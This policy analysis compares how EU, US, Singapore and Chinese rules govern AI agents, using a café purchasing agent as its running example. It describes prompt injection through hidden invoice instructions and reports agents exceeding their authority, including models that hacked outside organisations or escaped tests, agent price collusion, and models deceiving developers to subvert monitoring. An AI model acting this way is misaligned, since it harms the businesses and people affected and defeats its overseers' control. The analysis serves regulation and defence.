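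An agent with a memory can change its behaviour without a new release. A recruitment agent might read a year of managers' comments and begin to mark down applicants who have taken career breaks. If the provider can trace this change to particular stored comments, it can judge whether the change was within the limits it assessed, and correct it if not. Without that trace, the provider cannot tell a permitted adaptation from a substantial modification, and has no basis for claiming that the agent on the market is still the one it assessed.

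Even if the claim is right, some agents that learn could still be lawful. A provider could restrict what the memory holds, log each change to it and repeat its tests at intervals. How closely a provider must be able to trace a change is also open to interpretation, and no authority can settle that in a real case until the high-risk duties begin to apply.

### The model underneath

The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models applies to the large developer in the purchasing example. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The small firm would rely on that information when designing its agent. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a developer could meet the duty to inform with a few general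 caveats, and that the small firm has little power to demand more.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, which arises from the most advanced capabilities and can affect the EU market or public safety on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. One of the criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, concerns a model's autonomy and use of tools, and the Commission states on its page about agents that these can be decisive. This is one of the few places where the Act gives legal weight to the features that make a model suitable for an agent.

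Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how to do this. It is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They must also look for other systemic risks that follow from what their model can do. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider then tests the model, including with the tools and surrounding software that would turn it into an agent, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its scale.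 It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or delay its release until it has added further safeguards.

The Code also lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that providers of leading models have to consider. US federal documents rarely mention such multi-agent risks. The Code covers them only briefly, however. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, criticizes the Code for giving no guidance on how to reduce risks between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for them at all.

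These duties would do little to help the café chain because they concern harm on the scale of the EU market. Four hundred unwanted cartons of milk or a single false invoice would cause far less harm than that.

### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) set out the new timetable.

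| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026; new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
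| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Lawmakers delayed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. They chose fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished.

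If a system is already on the market when the Act's requirements for it take effect, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that releases a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new requirements as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That may be difficult, because developers often replace an agent's underlying model. The number of older agents the Act eventually covers could depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

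### Do the rules suit agents?

*Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for the non-profit The Future Society, gives a fairly favourable reading of the Act. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, Staes-Polet explained how two of the Act's chapters work together. The chapter on models requires the developer to consider what others will build, and the chapter on high-risk systems covers the finished agent if its use is on the Act's high-risk list. Each company contributes what it knows, so the developer maps the general ways in which a model could cause harm, the agent's provider works out specific scenarios, and the deployer has a simpler task, closer to filling in a form. Staes-Polet called it "an open question" whether agents would qualify as high-risk.

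*Regulating AI Agents* is much more critical, but Oueslati co-wrote it too, and its account of the Act's definitions builds on the 2025 report. Both works conclude that the Act covers agents through its rules for models and systems together. *Regulating AI Agents* also assesses whether the Act's duties would work and identifies five shortcomings. It concentrates on the most heavily regulated agents, those that are both high-risk and built on a model with systemic risk, and fewer of the duties apply to the cafés' agent.

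The first risk is that an agent performs badly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in an office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Article 15 requires accuracy, which presupposes a right answer, and there may not be one when an agent divides scarce housing aid among applicants. The article's robustness requirement fits better, but the Act explains robustness mainly in terms of backups and fail-safe plans. Those would not have prevented the vending business's losses, because nothing had broken down. Article 9 is broader, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information.

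The criticism of accuracy is strongest for such open-ended judgements. It is weaker for tasks like purchasing, where a provider could measure how often an agent orders the right quantity at the agreed price. A more general weakness is that the Act requires little of deployers, even though they decide which accounts an agent can reach and what it may do without approval. Their main duties on performance are to monitor a high-risk system and keep its logs.

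The Act gives model providers detailed duties on misuse, but gives agent providers only general duties on security and risk management. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that Article 15 lists attacks such as corrupted training data and adversarial examples, but not prompt injection. This gap may be smaller than they suggest, because the article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and hidden instructions in an invoice arguably fit that description. Their concern about safeguards is harder to answer, because filters work best on a single harmful request, and an attacker can split a fraud into many steps that each look harmless.

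The privacy argument is that the Act's data governance rules suit a dataset that a provider can inspect before release, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works. The cafés' agent may find a supplier's quote and an employee's sick note in the same inbox, and those rules don't specify which of them it may use later. Data protection law also applies, so the sick note may still be protected.

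Gardhouse and colleagues raise two concerns about equity. The first is that agents may mostly benefit people and firms that can afford good ones, which they say the Act addresses mainly through non-binding provisions. That is fair, but a law modelled on product safety was never likely to determine who can afford good agents. The second is that agents may make unfair decisions over long tasks. The Act's main safeguard here is an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which some deployers must complete before they use a high-risk system. Many private employers do not have to complete one, and Gardhouse and Oueslati consider the assessment too occasional for agents that change while in use. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that deployers must update the assessment when relevant elements change. This partly answers the objection, but only if the deployer notices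 the change.

The mismatch is easiest to see in oversight. The measures in Article 14 include the ability to halt a system in a safe state. But stopping an agent does not recover money it has already sent to a fraudster, and it may have made a hundred payments before anyone intervenes. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that real control requires automated logging and software that detects unusual behaviour, and that the Act treats oversight mostly as a matter of human attention. The Act does not describe what good oversight of agents looks like, but Article 12 does require logs, and nothing in Article 14 prevents a provider from making an agent wait for approval before it takes an irreversible step.

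Gardhouse and Oueslati propose correspondingly modest remedies. They ask for technical standards that deal explicitly with agents, and for AI Office guidance on how model providers should assess agentic uses, loss of control and interactions between agents. Neither would require a new law. The 2025 report also said that the standards would probably not deal fully with the risks from agents.

### Who enforces the rules

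The AI Office and national authorities split enforcement of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest. If the large developer sold its own purchasing agent, the AI Office would oversee both the agent and the model. Because the small firm makes the cafés' agent, a national authority would oversee the agent and the AI Office would oversee only the model. An investigation into a false invoice might have to establish whether the model or the harness was at fault before it was clear which regulator should act.

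Gardhouse and colleagues expect this division to slow down intervention. They also criticise the reliance on industry, which helps to write the standards and codes that it then has to follow, and they doubt that governments have the expertise to check the results. Regulators examine systems from time to time, whereas an agent acts continuously. The staff numbers support their concern about resources. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The whole office employs about 125, as reported in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

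The first enforcement effort concerning agents began within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including questions on safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office was looking into the two companies over the hacks. Uuk reports that the Commission later sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

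It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, and the courts may have to decide. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts models still under test. Four members of the European Parliament have complained of a gap in the law for the same reason. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development. But Article 2 limits the scope of the whole Act, so a company could argue that Article 55 does not apply to a model it has not released.

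Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

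Guidance has moved more slowly. Nannini and colleagues found in early 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, was still discussing agents as one possible subject for future advice. The Commission's most specific text on agents that buy things is its proposal for a separate law, the Digital Fairness Act. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the proposal would let consumers decide which of an agent's contracts need their confirmation. The café chain would not get that choice because it is a business.

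## What do US federal and state documents say about agents?

The US federal documents that deal most directly with agents are voluntary, and the main state laws on advanced AI bind the companies that train the largest models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written the most about agents, and the banking regulators left them out of their new guidance on models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address loss of control, but neither law imposes duties on a small firm that builds a purchasing agent on another company's model, or on a café chain that uses the agent.

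### NIST's general framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before most of today's agents existed. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The café chain could apply them by deciding who is responsible for the purchasing agent, listing the accounts it can reach, counting how often it orders the wrong quantity, and setting a spending limit in response.

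Parts of the framework suit agents well. It recommends a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and policies for risks from third-party software. However, Joshi, Finin and colleagues point out in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that the framework deliberately leaves open how to enforce such policies while a system is running. The chain could therefore follow the framework and still leave its payment limits in the agent's instructions, where a prompt injection might override them.

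A framework meant for medical scanners as well as chatbots can hardly be expected to specify payment controls, but that omission leaves a large gap for agents. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that intercepts each action, checks it against written rules and blocks anything the rules do not expressly permit. In preliminary measurements, each check took less than a hundredth of a second. The prototype only simulates credential verification, so it is better evidence that such checks can be fast than that they would withstand an attacker.

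In July 2024, NIST added a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. The profile lists twelve risks, most of which concern what a model produces or reveals, such as invented facts, dangerous instructions and private data. It also describes prompt injection, including instructions hidden in material that a system retrieves. None of the twelve risks is specifically about a system that exceeds its authority or about agents that interact badly.

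### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme specifically on AI agents on 17 February 2026. It covers industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on security and identity. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, companies may be slow to adopt agents if they cannot rely on them or connect them to other systems. The programme therefore aims to increase adoption as well as make agents safer. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the guidelines it will produce as voluntary.

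CAISI had already asked the public for advice in January, through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covered both attacks by outsiders and models that nobody has tampered with but that undermine security because they pursue a badly specified goal.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

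Few respondents wanted a separate set of rules for agents. Most commonly, they wanted NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, took this view and have an interest in keeping the frameworks they already use. But CSET, which maintains the AGORA archive, took the same view. The filings show only what organisations with the time and motive to respond wanted.

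NIST has since published work on both monitoring and identity. In March, NIST (2026) reported on gaps in monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a review of research. The report covers AI systems generally and records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking.

The work on identity is more specific to agents. An agent often acts through an employee's account or a shared password, so the logs may not show whether a person or the agent made a payment, or on whose authority. NIST asked for comments on this problem in a February paper and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

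Biometric Update summarises NIST's principles in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should become involved when the stakes are high. The system that authorises an agent's actions should be separate from the model that chooses them, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

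For the cafés, this might mean a credential that lets the agent order from three approved wholesalers, up to $500 a day, and that expires each evening. A fraudster who hid instructions in an invoice could still cause the model to try to pay a new account, but the credential would block the payment. The fraudster might still get the agent to order too much milk from an approved wholesaler, because that falls within its permissions.

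NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a detailed practice guide. The principles are not binding, but they are among the few pieces of federal advice that a small firm could build into its product.

### Agents that break out of their limits

NIST's other main text on agents is a set of ten practices for responding when an agent acts outside its limits. NIST published it on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its title refers to "super intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term does not imply that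 the systems are more intelligent than people. The order is also why CAISI is now CAISSI.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. It says these systems typically consist of at least one generative model and software that gives the model tools, and sometimes consist of several agents working together. This definition is close to the one used here.

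The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise a rule, control or security measure that the operator set to limit the task or keep people in charge. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or the information on it is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders, so the definition covers much more than hacking.

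Prompt injection falls outside this definition, because an attacker has instructed the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent pays $5,000 to an unapproved supplier. The payment could be a control incident if the agent judged the price too good to miss, but it would be an ordinary security matter if the agent followed an instruction hidden in an invoice. The distinction helps researchers who want to know how often agents go wrong without an attacker, but an operator may not know which kind of case it has until it has investigated. Both cases often call for the same first response, stopping the agent and blocking the payment.

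The voluntary practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA are intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The agencies assume that an agent will often find and exploit mistakes in its restrictions. They therefore advise developers to give an agent only the access it needs, route any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and have ways to stop the agent quickly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes further steps, such as planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. Before restarting an agent, developers should confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work.

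Under the practices, a developer should respond to an incident by coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and, where appropriate, informing the public. Existing law may require some of these reports, but sharing information specifically about control incidents and near misses is voluntary. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves victims exposed. The advice to coordinate with affected parties partly answers this criticism, but victims still depend on the developer to notice the incident and contact them. The practices are also not written for a company that finds an unknown agent in its network.

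MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident-response guide into a part on cybersecurity incidents and a part on misuse, malfunction and other harmful behaviour. The split would help with agents, since a purchasing agent can lose a company's money without a security breach. NIST also plans to study how logs should change so that investigators can reconstruct what an AI system did.

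In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord commits only these six companies, not the many others that build agents on their models.

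### What banks have to decide for themselves

Banks have used statistical models for decades to estimate whether a borrower will repay or to spot suspicious transfers, and regulators have long published guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong or misused. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI models from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (footnote 3). It does not define either term or otherwise mention agents.

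The same footnote says banks should use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance does not cover. For example, a bank might use a conventional statistical model to estimate each small-business loan applicant's chance of default, and an agent to gather documents, run the model, draft a decision and email the applicant. The guidance would cover the model but not the agent, even though both work on the same loan.

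The difference matters because the guidance assumes that a model turns data into a quantitative estimate. If the statistical model predicts that 4% of 1,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects about 40 defaults. If 90 default, it has good reason to investigate. An agent may take thirty steps for each applicant, and no single number measures whether it took them properly. The table compares what the guidance describes for the statistical model with some questions it leaves open for the agent.

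| Subject | What the guidance describes for the statistical model | What the bank must decide for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Validate the model, generally before its first use | Which tasks, tools and attacks to test, and how many failures to accept |
| Results | Compare outputs with what later happened | Whether to judge only the final decision or every step |
| Monitoring | Check performance as products, customers and data change | Which actions to review, how soon, and who can stop the agent |
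| New uses | Consider further analysis before extending the model beyond its purpose | Whether a new tool or a wider permission counts as a new use |
| Outside suppliers | Understand and validate the supplier's product, even if some details are secret | What information to demand from the model's developer, and what to do when the model changes |

New uses may be the easiest question to overlook. Joshi and colleagues describe how an agent in financial services starts as an aid to human decisions, and staff then relax the requirement to confirm its actions and raise the limits on what it can do alone. After enough small changes, the agent has the powers of a high-risk system under controls designed for a cautious trial. A bank could prevent this by requiring a new review whenever an agent gains a permission, but SR 26-2 neither requires nor recommends one.

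The exclusion matters less because the guidance is not binding. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, even for the models it covers, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a chapter on agents would have been of limited use to many smaller banks.

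Bankers have read the footnote in different ways. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that it does not relieve banks of responsibility, because other rules on what they do with AI's output still apply. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, stresses how much bankers now have to work out alone. These views are compatible, since a bank remains responsible for an agent that treats loan applicants unlawfully but has less help deciding which tests and controls would satisfy a supervisor.

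The regulators' reason for the exclusion is understandable for detailed instructions, which could soon be out of date, but less convincing for general principles. Independent review, an inventory of systems in use and regular monitoring would be sensible for agents too, and banks can adopt them voluntarily. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that the agencies would soon ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

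### State laws on the largest models

State legislatures have gone further than the federal government in imposing binding duties, but on a narrower group. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

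New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in early 2026 to follow SB 53 closely. The table compares the two laws.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
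| Who is bound | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Does it address autonomy or loss of control? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duties for a firm that only builds or runs an agent on another company's model | None | None |

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists SB 53 among the major policy frameworks that explicitly address loss of control. The law does so mainly through its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the behaviours the law lists. These include a model evading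 the control of its developer or user, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This describes an agent, although the law refers only to models. The law's harm threshold excludes nearly everything that could go wrong at the café chain. If a purchasing agent cheated a wholesaler out of $10,000, its act might be one that would count as theft if a person did it, but the loss would be one hundred-thousandth of the law's $1 billion figure.

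A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. These duties matter for agents because a developer may use its most capable agents for its own research and coding months before it sells them, and a law that applied only from release would not cover that period.

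SB 53 also legally requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal definition of a control incident is much broader, but it comes with only a request to share information voluntarily. For example, if an agent under test entered another company's server without instructions and nobody was hurt, the incident could meet the federal definition. It would be reportable under SB 53 only if it met a narrower criterion, such as the one for deception.

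The small firm has no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model. Its position would be less clear if it fine-tuned one, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. The law counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later changes a developer makes to an existing model. On a broad reading, a few hours of fine-tuning could make the small firm a frontier developer, though on a narrower reading the law would not cover it because it did not train the original model. Even on the broad reading, the heaviest duties would apply only if the firm's revenue exceeded $500 million.

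In September 2026, California enacted two further laws on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal for private bodies that would certify AI models and applications, and AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors. Certifying applications would suit agents better than a rule that covers only training, because an assessor could examine an agent's tools and permissions as well as its model.

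Illinois has its own law on advanced AI, SB 315, and the growing number of state laws has strengthened calls for a single national rule. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override many of them. The order itself did not repeal any state law, but Congress can override state laws by statute, federal agencies can sometimes do so by regulation, and courts can strike them down. If SB 53 and the RAISE Act were overridden without a replacement, developers would no longer have binding duties on loss of control and internal use, and the federal texts on agents would remain voluntary.

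## What have Singapore, China and other governments said about agents?

Singapore and China each issued a policy document specifically about AI agents in the first half of 2026. Singapore's document gives companies voluntary advice on deploying agents. China's is a plan for regulators and industry that leaves most of the binding detail to later rules and standards. In August, Australia's industry department published a research report on the risks of agents interacting with each other, which US federal documents rarely mention. The report is not binding, but it explains better than either policy document why a company's safeguards weaken once its agents deal with other companies' agents.

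### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the country's framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is a May revision that adds case studies and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. A few months before the launch, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published a discussion paper on securing agents, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

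The framework is for any organisation that deploys an agent, whether it built or bought the agent, so it would cover the café chain. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Following the framework would not excuse the chain if its agent broke a contract.

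IMDA names five kinds of harm, which the purchasing agent could cause in these ways:

- Erroneous actions: it books a delivery for the wrong day.
- Unauthorised actions: it places an order that needed a manager's approval.
- Biased or unfair actions: it favours one supplier over another for no good reason.
- Data breaches: it sends a supplier the chain's confidential sales figures.
- Disruption to connected systems: it overwhelms a wholesaler's website with requests.

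These categories describe what went wrong, whatever the cause. If an agent pays an account that nobody approved, the payment is unauthorised whether or not a fraudster planted the instruction. The US definition of a control incident, by contrast, depends on whether an attacker was involved, which can take time to establish. IMDA's list is therefore easier to use soon after a failure. The list does not include loss of control. Most of the advice concerns what one organisation can do about its own agents.

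### What Singapore advises companies to do

IMDA advises companies to start by asking whether a task suits an agent. The two properties of the agent that matter most are its action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, and its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The cafés' agent could choose products freely and still do limited harm if it could order only from three approved wholesalers.

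The company then estimates how likely and how severe a failure would be. Severity depends partly on whether someone can undo the action, and IMDA notes that contracts and sales are hard to undo because they create obligations. A failure becomes more likely as the agent gains autonomy, takes on more complex tasks, or reads more outside material, such as invoices.

In one of the case studies, Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, turned such estimates into rules. It scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which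 include security changes. The café chain could treat the weekly milk order like a password reset and a change to a supplier's bank details like a security change. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licences but no error rate, so it is not evidence that Dayos sorted the requests correctly.

IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions that a model may not follow. NIST's later principles on agent identity take the same approach. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent with such limits to run its payroll. Each month, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that sets which employees' records the agent can use, which expenses qualify and how much it can transfer. Secure hardware stores the salaries and account numbers where the agent cannot access them, and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. An attacker who manipulated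 the model could not extract a salary from it, but the agent might still pay a false expense claim that fell within the limits.

IMDA also advises companies to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, and no more authority than the person it acts for. It acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well when one agent serves several people or creates other agents to help it.

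IMDA is more specific about human oversight than the EU AI Act. It recommends that a person approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and that the system refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. It also recommends checking the people who give approval, because they tend to over-trust a system that has worked well. Companies can track how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take to decide. A café manager who accepts 500 orders in a row, each within two seconds, has probably stopped reading them. But the rejection rate could also be low because the agent orders well, so the chain would need to check a sample of approved orders to tell the difference.

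IMDA advises companies to test an agent's whole sequence of steps before release, many times and in conditions close to real use. Google and three Singapore agencies tried this with agents that operate a web browser as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything. IMDA warns elsewhere in its framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the cause is uncertain. Another agent, which tested chatbots for safety, sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to.

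After testing, the company should begin with trained users, trusted tools and low-risk systems, and keep monitoring the agent. It should also make sure staff can still do the work themselves. A café manager who has never placed an order will find it hard to spot a bad one or take over when the agent fails.

IMDA's January version gave only two short examples of how interacting agents' errors could spread or their goals could clash. The May revision adds several more problems, including the uncontrolled spread of agents within a company, misunderstandings between agents, and collusion. For instance, pricing agents at different companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this in older pricing algorithms and are still studying it in agents built on language models. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured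 messages instead of free text, that companies limit the memory agents share, and that testers examine agents together as well as separately. It acknowledges that testing is harder when the agents belong to different organisations.

### China's plan for agents

China's standards experts set out their view of AI risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework came from the country's most influential AI standards body and shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The framework grades risks by level, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the framework also gives technical recommendations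 for each stage of development and use. The framework covers AI in general and is a roadmap for standards, so its recommendations would bind a company only if a law or a mandatory standard adopted them.

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions specifically on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. The Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

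The Opinions' most distinctive idea is to sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. At the cafés, a manager might keep the choice of which bank account to pay, approve any order above a set amount, and leave routine orders to the agent. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group.

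The Opinions also divide agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require companies to file information about an agent, submit it for testing or recall it. For lower-risk uses, such as office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The purchasing agent would probably fall into this lower-risk group. As under the EU AI Act, its control over money would matter less than its sector.

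Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the Opinions "implementation guidelines". They set out work for regulators and industry bodies, much of it to "study" or "explore" something, and contain few rules that currently bind companies. Binding rules may follow. The Opinions support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, and China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the government's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI law.

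The Opinions mention many risks in a sentence or two each, including data poisoning, privacy leaks, fraud, actions beyond the user's authorisation and loss of operational control. On the scale that the MIT and CSET researchers used for US documents, most of these passages would probably count as mentions rather than good coverage. The Opinions also mention that children and older people may become addicted to agents or emotionally dependent on them, a concern that is not among Singapore's five harms.

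Unlike Singapore's plans for interacting agents, China's include shared infrastructure. The Opinions propose registration platforms that would give each agent a digital identity and list its declared capabilities, developer and certifications. With such a register, a dairy wholesaler could look up the cafés' agent before accepting its order. The Opinions also call for research on payments between agents and ways to resolve conflicts among them.

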